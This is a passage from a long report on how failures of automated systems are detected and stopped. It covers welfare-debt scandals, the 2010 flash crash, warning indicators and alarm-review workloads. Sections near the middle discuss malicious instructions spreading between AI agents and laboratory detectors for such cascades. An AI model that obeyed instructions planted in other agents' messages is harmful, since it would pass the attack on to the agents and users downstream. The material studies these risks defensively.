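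Stopping new decisions did not help people who already had a debt. The state at first said that its law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public (2016), Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, replied that federal officials had told his office otherwise. In early 2017 the agency reached an agreement in the *Zynda* suit that made its newer practices binding. It finished its review that August, two years after the switch-off, and then began to refund more than $20.8 million.

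Even corrections could fail to reach people. In October 2016 the agency mailed Mendyk a new decision, but it was returned as undeliverable. By then the agency had taken $5,983.71 from her refunds and wages. Her case was complicated because she had misreported her earnings, which she said was a mistake, and later signed a court settlement that accepted the fraud finding.

Compensation beyond refunds took far longer. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that Bauserman and others could sue the state for damages. In January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped the automatic decisions, a court approved $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That is an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the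 agency's supervisors were not personally liable, because they hadn't violated any clearly established law (summarized in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

### Australia: an average treated as a payslip

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in July 2015 and tried to recover overpaid welfare by comparing tax records with the earnings people had reported each fortnight. The tax records often gave only a total for the year. If a person didn't supply payslips, the system spread that total evenly over the year.

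Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, although she reported everything correctly. CSG had recommended a similar method in Michigan for cases where the employer hadn't replied and the claimant had no credible record of earnings.

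When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The royal commission that investigated Robodebt reported in 2023 that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging didn't fit the law. The government went ahead without changing the law.

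In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding judgment, but the government didn't file one, and it kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn about the ruling. A month later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the scheme that recommended clearer letters and other improvements but didn't decide whether averaging was lawful.

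In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato that was about to test the method.

### The Netherlands: a small shortfall and a year's benefit

Dutch parents pay part of their childcare costs, and the tax authority pays a benefit in advance towards the rest. For years the authority read the law as all or nothing. If a family received €10,000 and was supposed to pay €2,000 itself, but could prove only €1,900, the authority could reclaim the whole €10,000. A proportionate rule might have reclaimed 5% of the benefit, or €500.

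Software had a smaller role in the Dutch childcare benefits affair than in the Michigan and Australian cases. A risk model selected applications for officials to check, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had discriminated by using nationality to select them. In the best-known case, officials stopped benefits for roughly 300 families in 2014 because they suspected fraud at a childminding agency the families used. The affair as a whole harmed tens of thousands of parents, many of whom received demands for tens of thousands of euros.

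In March 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote that it had treated the 300 or so families wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation in August 2017.

Appeals gave the authority little reason to doubt its rule, because the country's highest administrative court had repeatedly upheld it. The court changed its interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the next month.

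### Which delays a dashboard would have shortened

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in use | October 2013 | July 2015 | By 2014 |
| Early warning inside | Consultants' advice during design | Legal advice, late 2014 | Legal memo, March 2017 |
| Early warning outside | Lawsuit, April 2015 | Tribunal ruling, March 2017 | Ombudsman, August 2017 |
| Rule stopped | August 2015 | November 2019 | October 2019 |
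| From the outside warning to the stop | 4 months | 32 months | 26 months |
| From first use to the stop | 22 months | 52 months | About five years or more |

A live dashboard would have helped most in Michigan, where 18 months passed before the lawsuit. It could have shown how many fraud findings rested on an unanswered questionnaire and how many letters had come back. Neither count requires knowing who had committed fraud, and both were available within weeks of the first decisions. But the agency wanted to find more fraud, so its managers might have seen a steep rise in fraud findings as a success.

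In Australia, lawyers had identified the legal flaw before the first debt, so the detection delay D for that flaw was zero or less. Almost all of the 52 months was reaction time R. A dashboard might have shown sooner how many people had debts based on averages, but it couldn't have made officials act on advice they already had.

The Dutch figures are harder to divide. Before 2017, a dashboard of court results would have been worse than no information, because it would have shown the tax authority winning. A count of families who lost a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall would have been more useful, because it measures the harm whether or not the courts approve. After the March 2017 memo, much of the delay came from managers refusing to act on what they had been told. Trading firms have also ignored alerts, but their losses appear in their own accounts.

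### Remedies

The case for checking random samples is the strongest. US states already re-investigate random samples of paid and denied unemployment claims under a federal programme. A sample drawn from fraud findings would have quickly exposed MiDAS's errors. If 85% of the findings made by software alone were wrong, 20 random files would have contained about 17 errors, and the chance of finding fewer than ten would have been well below one in 1,000. Checking the files would have meant contacting those 20 people, which might have taken a week or two.

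Sending complaint data to an outside body can also work, though the evidence is mixed. The US Department of Labor received Gray's memorandum in May 2015. The state agency stopped automatic decisions three months later, and a federal review led it to reconsider cases including Mendyk's. The lawsuit was under way at the same time, so nobody can say whether it or the federal involvement mattered more. The Australian Ombudsman had complaints about Robodebt in early 2017, but the scheme ran for more than two years afterwards. An outside body needs to see the agency's legal advice as well as its complaints, and it needs the power to demand a change.

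Tribunal decisions help only if someone is required to look for their common cause. Gerdes describes a Michigan case in which an administrative judge found that the agency had denied a claimant due process because it never identified the false statement. The same defect could have affected thousands of other notices. A higher state body reversed the decision because the judge had exceeded his authority. A better rule would require an agency that loses on a general point to either appeal within a set time or apply the ruling to every similar case. Under such a rule, Australia could not have left the 2017 tribunal decision unappealed and continued as before.

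The last proposal is an automatic pause when judges overturn too many decisions. None of the three governments had one, so its performance can only be modelled. Suppose the agency with 100,000 decisions pauses whenever judges overturn more than 20 of 50 appeals. If it normally gets 5% of decisions wrong, a batch of 50 has less than one chance in 1,000 of triggering a pause by accident. If 20% are wrong, the pause triggers about 98% of the time. But if letters also go missing, so that only 2% of people with wrong decisions appeal, it triggers only about one time in eight.

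A pause should therefore have a second trigger that doesn't depend on appeals, such as a high share of people who never reply. Collection should also pause early in each individual case. If a protest had automatically suspended collection, the agency could not have taken Bauserman's tax refund while his case was open.

Stopping every decision would let some real fraud go unpunished, since the review upheld 15% of the findings MiDAS made without human involvement. Suspending only penalties and seizures would cost the state much less, because it could still collect a valid debt a few months later.

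Michigan passed a law that bars fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. This would have stopped MiDAS in its original form. But the agency also reversed 44% of the findings in which an investigator had taken part, so the law would work much better alongside a monthly review of randomly sampled findings.

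## How failures spread, and whether they give warning

The false fraud findings in Michigan all came from the same rules, and none of them caused another. Trading programs and AI agents can fail in a worse way, because one system's mistake can become the next system's input. A failure that spreads this way can grow very large within minutes, so it matters greatly whether there are warning signs.

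### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, usually written R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. (It has nothing to do with the reaction time in D + R < T.) Suppose R is 0.5 and 1,000 agents fail for separate reasons. They cause 500 more failures, which cause 250 more, then 125, and so on, until about 2,000 agents have failed. For a single initial failure, the average total is

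S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying S by R gives the same series without its first term. So S − RS = 1, and S = 1 ÷ (1 − R).

| R | Average total failures per initial failure | The same if R rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100 |

When R is 0.5, raising it by 0.01 makes almost no difference, but when R is 0.98, the same rise doubles the damage. Once R reaches one, the formula no longer applies, and failures can keep spreading until something stops them or no systems are left to fail.

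Few monitors could measure a change that small. Suppose an investigator traces the direct consequences of 1,000 failures and counts 980 further ones. If those consequences occur independently and at random, the true R could plausibly be anywhere from 0.92 to 1.04, and the average total could be anywhere from 12 failures to infinitely many. Narrowing the range for R to between 0.97 and 0.99 would take about 38,000 failures, and R might well change during the count. A software update that made agents check prices twice as often could change it.

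A record of small incidents isn't very reassuring either. On the same assumptions, when R is 0.98, about 38% of initial failures cause no others, and just over half of cascades end after one or two failures, counting the first. The average of 50 failures comes from a few very large cascades that may not have happened yet.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, apply the same idea to a malicious instruction passed between AI agents. They set R = k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader both obeys the instruction and passes it on. In a published test they cite, the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed 10.7% of planted instructions. With nine readers per message, R would be 0.96. With ten, it would be 1.07, and one compromised agent would have a 14% chance of starting an outbreak that never dies out.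 With 20, that chance would be 85%.

These are calculations, not observed outbreaks. An agent that obeys an instruction won't always pass it on, so Wang and Saxena treat the 10.7% as an upper limit for p. They also assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. But the product k × p shows that making a model twice as resistant doesn't reduce the spread if each message then reaches twice as many agents.

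Harm can also spread between agents that nobody has compromised, as it did when the two cafés' agents reacted to each other's milk purchases. Screening messages for malicious text wouldn't prevent this, because each agent responds only to a price or a stock level.

### Telling a common shock from a cascade

In a common shock, such as the bad update that made forty cafés order too much milk, R is zero. One way to recognize such a shock is to compare how much the average loss varies for groups of different sizes.

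Suppose each of n agents has a daily loss with standard deviation σ, and the losses of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the average loss is then

σ² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

The formula adds n terms for the agents' own variation and n × (n − 1) terms for the pairs, then divides by n². The part with n in it shrinks as the group grows, but adding agents cannot bring the variance below the remaining part, σ² × r. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss when σ is $100.

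| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $32 | $38 | $53 |
| 100 | $10 | $24 | $46 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $22 | $45 |

An insurer that covered 10,000 independent agents could predict its average loss very closely. If the agents' losses had a correlation of 0.2, covering 10,000 would make the prediction hardly more accurate than covering 100. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 under the standard formula for equally correlated forecasters.

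As long as R stays well below one, cascades multiply the variance of the number of failures by roughly 1 ÷ (1 − R)³. When R is 0.9, that factor is 1,000, so a million agents are only as predictable as 1,000 independent ones. But unlike with a shared cause, the variation in average losses keeps falling toward zero as the group grows. A supervisor who finds that average losses vary as much across 10,000 firms as across 100 should therefore suspect a shared cause.

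The test fails when R is close to one, because a single cascade can then reach most of the group. The supervisor would need to look at the order of events instead. A common shock hits systems at about the same time even if they have no dealings with one another, while a cascade spreads along the links between them. Establishing the order requires records with synchronized clocks.

Cascades and common shocks need different remedies. Cutting the links between firms can stop a cascade but does nothing about a fault in something they all bought from the same supplier. Using a wider range of models helps with common shocks, but the benefit is limited because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Of the 15 academic designs for AI trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 run on the GPT-4 family of models and 14 read news.

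### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The flash crash is the best-documented cascade among automated traders. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The sequence below follows the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
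| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorb much of the early selling along with other buyers |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell what they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule at the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
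| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers vanish from many individual shares, some of which trade for a cent |
| 2:51 | The program finishes, having kept selling as the price rose |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program's only instruction was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Its designer presumably took high volume to mean plenty of buyers. But the high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If volume rose from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute in this way, the program's sales would rise from 1,800 to 5,400. Faster selling in turn gave the traders more contracts to pass around.

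Other traders were also selling heavily. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. By then, all traders reducing their holdings, rather than trading in and out, had sold a net 80,000 or so, while those adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000.

The size of the first sale was also a poor guide to what would follow. Within the previous year, the same company had sold as many contracts in one day without causing a crash, but it had taken more than five hours to sell them. On 6 May traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than half their early-morning level. With fewer buyers waiting, each sale moved the price further and was more likely to set off another, so R had in effect risen before the program started.

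Someone watching the offers to buy could have seen them thinning out at the time. That would have been a reason for caution, but order books also thin out on days when nothing happens.

The price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes when the exchange's rule paused trading. The rule depended only on how far the next trades would move the price, so it could work without an explanation of the crash. Drum (2010) remarked that the pause suggested events were no longer happening at human speeds. Prices steadied immediately afterwards, although a single episode can't prove that the pause was the cause.

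Explaining the crash took much longer. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC collected data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, and the best quotes, millisecond by millisecond, at every exchange for over 7,800 securities. Staff published preliminary findings after 12 days and the final report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

The final report on the crash did not blame manipulation, but in 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that day, intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is still in dispute.

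### VPIN and the claim of two hours' warning

An automatic pause starts only after prices have moved. A measure called VPIN, short for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, was supposed to do better. It works as follows:

1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, for example 1,000 contracts each.
2. In each bucket, estimate how many contracts changed hands because a buyer was in a hurry, and how many because a seller was.
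3. Take the difference between the two, ignoring which is larger.
4. Average the differences over the last 50 buckets and divide by the size of a bucket.

VPIN is 0.2 if buyers account for 600 contracts in a typical bucket and sellers for 400, and 0.9 if the split is 950 to 50. Firms that continuously offer to buy and sell lose money when everyone else is trading in one direction, often because the others know something these firms don't. They may respond by withdrawing, which leaves the market vulnerable to a crash.

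Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification* quotes Marcos López de Prado, one of VPIN's inventors, as saying that it could have anticipated trouble on 6 May "two hours in advance" and would be much more effective than a circuit breaker. Two hours would have been ample time for people to react.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the flash crash*, tested the claim and rejected it. They found that VPIN reached its record high only after the crash, and that it predicted short-term price movements poorly. The predictive power it did have came mainly from a built-in relation with the amount of trading.

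That relation comes from step 2. An early version of VPIN counted each minute of trading as all buying if the price rose and all selling if it fell. Suppose a bucket takes ten quiet minutes to fill, and the price rises in six of them and falls in four. The imbalance is about 20%. On a frantic day, a single minute can fill the bucket, and the imbalance is then 100% even if buyers and sellers were evenly matched. VPIN therefore rises when trading is heavy, and since heavy trading and large price moves tend to persist, it seems to predict them. When Andersen and Bondarenko used the true direction of each trade instead of an estimate, their result was the opposite of the inventors'.

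In a rejoinder also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that they didn't advocate the method the critics had attacked, and that independent research supported the measure. But the critics had also tested a later version and reached similar conclusions. In *Reflecting on the VPIN dispute* (2014), they reported that VPIN did not improve predictions of volatility after controlling for current volume and volatility, both of which are easy to observe.

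The critics' case is stronger, mainly because they compared VPIN with simple alternatives. A new warning signal is useful only if it improves on the measures a monitor already uses. Even if VPIN did peak two hours before one crash, that would be weak evidence of its value without a count of similar peaks on days when nothing went wrong.

### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Another proposed warning signal, critical slowing down, comes from ecology and climate science. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. A lake close to turning permanently murky, for example, takes longer to clear after each storm.

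The simplest model is

today's deviation = a × yesterday's deviation + a new random disturbance

where a lies between zero and one. If a is 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance remains after five days. If a is 0.9, 59% remains, and new disturbances pile up on top of old ones. Two things change that a monitor can measure. Each reading resembles the one before it more closely, so the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive readings) rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The readings also spread out, and their variance roughly quadruples. The arithmetic resembles that of the branching ratio, since the effects of one disturbance add up to 1 ÷ (1 − a).

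Rising autocorrelation has limits as a warning signal, even in theory. An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from 100 daily readings has a margin of error of about 0.17 either way, so a rise to 0.6 could easily be chance. The signal also works only if the system approaches its tipping point gradually, so it gives no warning when a bad update or a $4 billion sale suddenly pushes a healthy system past that point.

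Evidence of critical slowing down before financial crises is mixed. *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2019) found it most clearly before the stock-market crash of October 1987, with less consistent results for three later crises. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal and colleagues, 2016) found that stock indices became more variable before major crashes, but their autocorrelation didn't reliably rise. One possible reason is that traders remove any predictable pattern in prices by profiting from it.

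*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a more general problem. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could collapse only by chance, without approaching a tipping point. When they selected only the runs that had collapsed, these often showed the supposed warning signs anyway. A system that collapses by chance has usually had a series of random shocks in the same direction, which looks much like a slow recovery.

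Suppose 50 of 1,000 markets crash, and a warning signal appears beforehand in 30 of those 50 and in 190 of the 950 that don't. A researcher who studies only the crashes reports that the signal preceded 60% of them. A supervisor who acts on every signal is right 30 times out of 220, or about 14% of the time. Many studies of past crises begin with a list of crises, so they can't show how often a signal is followed by one.

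### Predicting banking crises

Models of banking crises are easier to judge, because economists have tested them on calm years as well as bad ones. Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, used data from 34 countries and found that the best single indicator was the credit gap, which measures how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. A gap of more than four percentage points came before nearly 80% of crises, but it also gave a false alarm in about 18% of the observations without a crisis.

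If a crisis starts in 4% of years, those rates mean that about 15% of warnings are correct. That can be enough to justify a mild precaution, such as asking banks to hold more capital, which does limited harm if no crisis comes. It would not justify closing a market. The warning also comes about a year ahead, so a regulator has time to investigate.

More recent models can use far more detail. *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (Gilson, 2026) describes a neural network that Antonio Coppola of Stanford and Christopher Clayton of Yale trained on 14 years of data about what investors hold. The data ended in 2019, but the network accurately predicted how investors traded during the market crash of early 2020. It can also assess new investors or assets without retraining.

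Testing a model on a crash that came after its training data is much stronger evidence than fitting it to past crashes. But the network predicted who would sell during a crash that had already started, not that a crash was coming. Gilson gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for crises, and neither could be calculated from one crash. Regulators would most likely use such a model to see which investors would have to sell if prices fell, and so where R might be high.

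Coppola and Clayton also warn that a published prediction can change what it predicts. Investors might buy risky assets because they expect the model to prompt a rescue, or move their risks where the regulator can't see them. Neither effect would show up in a test on past data. They suggest combining such models with economic theory about what an intervention would do, and Coppola says the approach still needs much more research and development.

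### A simulated market full of AI traders

Nobody has yet observed a market crash caused by AI agents, so the evidence on such crashes comes from simulations. Wang and Saxena first gave three language models 108 descriptions of a market, three times each. In every case the model held 300 shares and could buy, sell or do nothing. Half the descriptions included an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation. The DeepSeek and Google models sold whenever the headline appeared, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of those cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

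Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents followed these measured habits, each making a decision every four minutes. After the fake headline, the price fell by at least 5% in the following shares of runs with DeepSeek agents.

| Agents | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 | 100% |

A firm that tested its product with 100 agents would probably have concluded that it was safe. Prices also gave little warning. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 until the sell orders arrived four minutes after the headline, then dropped to about $91. Monitoring the news or the agents' pending orders, rather than the price alone, might have given four minutes' warning.

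The headline acts mainly as a common shock, because it reaches most agents directly. Other runs tested for a cascade by having an outside program sell shares without any news. On its own, the program lowered the price by 2.6%. DeepSeek agents tended to sell when the price was falling and they had already lost money, so their sales prompted further sales. With 300 of them in the market, the program caused a crash in 94% of runs. Luna agents ignored price moves and made no difference.

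A larger sale, modelled on the 2010 flash crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. A mix of all three models reduced the drop to 12.8%. The mix did far less to prevent the crash caused by the headline, which still occurred in 92% of runs with 200 agents.

The results depend on some strong simplifications. The agents trade only one share, which is thinly traded, and they all decide at equal intervals. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own interval of one to ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still did so in 97% of runs with 600. The precise thresholds therefore mean little for real markets. It is more believable that a threshold exists, and that a fairly small increase in the number of agents is enough to cross it.

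The same experiments suggest that tests based on famous incidents can be misleading. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report an explosion at the White House that had injured Barack Obama. When Google's model was given that tweet, it sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96%. The model had apparently memorized the incident, which would not help it recognize a new hoax.

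### Investors that learn to run

A run on a fund is another kind of cascade. Investors who withdraw early force the fund to sell assets cheaply, which leaves less for the remaining investors and gives them a reason to withdraw too. Four economists simulated such runs in a paper published by the European Central Bank and summarized the simulations in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments. The others were language models that reasoned about each decision.

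When the fund carried some risk of default, all the Q-learning investors withdrew, even when the economy was strong and they would have done better to stay. The economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove and never sat on any stove again.

Suppose withdrawing always pays $1, while staying pays $1.50 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.35. A program starts with the correct estimate of $1.35 for staying and gives each new result a weight of one half. After a single default, its estimate falls to 0.5 × $1.35 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.675. Withdrawing now looks better, so the program withdraws almost every time and gets few chances to correct its estimate. Its withdrawals also make staying less attractive for the others.

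A supervisor could not have predicted this run by monitoring the fund, because the cause was what the programs had learned. A supervisor might get some warning by testing the programs beforehand, for instance by checking whether they withdraw from a healthy fund.

The language models didn't overreact to defaults, and none of them withdrew when the economy was strong. They were hard to predict in middling conditions, where it makes sense to stay if others stay and to leave if others leave. Identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. *Ex Machina*, the full paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found that giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy made the models act more alike.

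This suggests that a shared model does not always produce a common shock. Nearly all of Wang and Saxena's agents sold on the same headline because it clearly favored selling. But when the right choice depends on what others will do, copies of one model may choose differently. A supervisor would need to know both how many agents run on the same model and what they are responding to.

### Detectors for cascades among agents

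Messages between agents might give warning of a cascade even if prices do not. Two research groups have built detectors that monitor the pattern of communication for signs of a cascade, on the theory that the pattern changes before any single message looks wrong. Both groups have tested their detectors only in the laboratory.

*Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of 12 to 15 AI agents working on long tasks. After each round of messages, its detector maps which agents are influencing which and measures whether information is circulating within a group or passing through a few fragile links. The detector has learned from healthy teams how the map normally changes with the content of the messages, and it raises an alarm when the two stop matching.

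When the researchers attacked a team, the detector raised the alarm an average of 10.2 rounds before the first openly harmful message. The average lead was 5.8 rounds for a version that read only the content. For failures without an attacker, caused by things like short memory or slow replies, the average lead was 3.4 rounds. The 3.4-round figure is harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues measure the lead from the first openly harmful message, but also say that these failures produced none.

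Close cooperation evidently looks a lot like the start of a cascade, so it can trigger false alarms. In tests on periods when healthy teams were communicating with unusual intensity, the detector wrongly flagged 7% of the periods, compared with 32% for a version that used only the map.

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tracks influence between agents through four channels: messages, shared memory, tools and code execution. Its detector doesn't need examples of earlier attacks. For each pair of agents, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what the other does next. It raises an alarm when total influence is growing and previously separate patterns of influence are merging, as long as the change is also abrupt, spreads across channels or lasts.

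They tested it on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each run in four software frameworks for teams of agents. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, it caught 72% to 89% of attacks, depending on the framework and the type of attack, and 63% to 83% within five turns of the start. In one framework, an AI model that read the last ten turns of each conversation caught 61% of attacks overall and 44% within five turns.

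The paper's exact figures are uncertain because it reports inconsistent detection rates for a framework in which agents debate one another. Its detailed results show rates of 72% to 76%, but its comparison with other methods gives 84%. An overall rate can't be higher than every rate it combines, so the two sets of results must differ in some way the paper doesn't explain.

If only one run in 1,000 contained a real cascade, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 60 false alarms for every correct alarm.

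Both detectors need a complete record of what every agent sent and received. One company could supply that for its own team of agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish that situation from two others, in which agents meet on a shared platform with agreed rules or on the open internet with no common authority. They argue that interactions in those two settings can produce failures that no single organization's controls can reach. Two cafés and a wholesaler would have to pool their agents' records before either detector could run, and the wholesaler may not want its customers to see its records.

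Both groups also measure warning in rounds or turns of conversation rather than in hours or minutes. Ten rounds give people more than a week to respond if agents exchange messages once a day, but only 50 seconds if each round takes five seconds. Fifty seconds would be too short for the café's manager, who needed 15 minutes to read a message and switch off one agent.

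## From an alarm to a decision

The café's manager handles one message about one agent, but a bank may get thousands of alarms a day, spread over several teams. The bank's reaction time R covers choosing which alarm to open first, finding out what is wrong, reaching someone authorized to stop the system, and telling the outsiders who could lose money or data.

### Three thousand alarms a day

Suppose a payment company's detectors raise 3,000 alarms a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours a day, so the company needs about 63 full-time reviewers if each spends eight hours a day on alarms. If lunch, training and meetings leave only six hours, it needs 84.

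A team of 63 working full shifts can clear 3,024 alarms a day. In a week with 10% more alarms than usual, it falls behind by 276 a day and has a backlog of 1,380 by the fifth evening.

Queues also form when there are enough reviewers on average, because alarms arrive in bunches. For a single reviewer, with alarms that arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before she opens an alarm is

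wait = s × u ÷ (1 − u)

where s is the average time an alarm takes and u is the share of her time that alarms fill. With s at ten minutes:

| Alarms per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 5.94 | 99% | 16 hours 30 minutes |

When staff go from being busy 80% of the time to 90%, they review an eighth more alarms, but the wait for review more than doubles. A manager who looks only at how busy the staff are will see this as an improvement.

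A large team with a shared queue does far better, because whoever finishes first takes the next alarm. With 63 reviewers who are busy 99% of the time, the average wait would settle at about 18 minutes, and with 70 reviewers it would be well under a minute. But these averages assume a steady flow. If a bad model update sets off 2,000 alarms at once, the last of them waits more than five hours, even with all 63 reviewers working. Software that groups alarms by model version could turn those 2,000 into one case, if the traces record the version.

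### Opening the wrong alarm first

Responding to one alarm while missing another can be worse than missing both. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading firm describes an example from May 2018. A client wanted to move a holding from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

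The rejections appeared in a monitoring tool that didn't rank alerts by value or show which ones belonged together, so staff handled them in sequence. They saw the rejected purchase, split it in two, and placed an order for two million shares in the closing auction with no price limit. They found the rejected sale only after the auction closed. Without a matching sale, the large purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

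The bank decided the tool should rank alerts by value and urgency. That is sensible for a trading desk, but ranking by value would put the benefits agency's error, $30 a month from each of 2,000 people, at the bottom of the list.

Ten minutes may also be too short for a diagnosis. When a detector flags one of the client checks in Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgment was defensible or discriminatory. A reviewer who is good at sorting alarms may not know enough about lending to decide that.

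### What reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simulated flight task. All participants had the same gauges, but only some had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When the computer failed to alert them to an event, those participants responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without the computer.

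Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

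People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Correct alarms are often about that rare. In the earlier example of a payment network, only 99 of 10,098 alarms were correct. If reviewers missed 30% of those 99, the network would stop about 69 harmful transactions. The true share missed could be quite different, because the study tested images rather than payment records.

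Airports deal with the problem by inserting fictitious weapons into the images that screeners see. A company that gets 3,000 alarms a day, 1% of them correct, could add 300 cases a day that it knows to be bad. About 10% of the alarms would then point to bad cases, and the company would learn how many its reviewers miss. Reviewing the added cases would take another 50 hours of work a day.

The evidence on alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because they get too many, comes more from records of ordinary work than from experiments. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them of recommended treatment. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Patients who trigger many reminders may also be harder to treat, so the number of reminders may not explain the whole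 drop. Surveys provide even weaker evidence. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among security analysts, who can face thousands of alerts a day, but burnout doesn't measure how many attacks they miss.

### Knight Capital: 97 emails before the opening

In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

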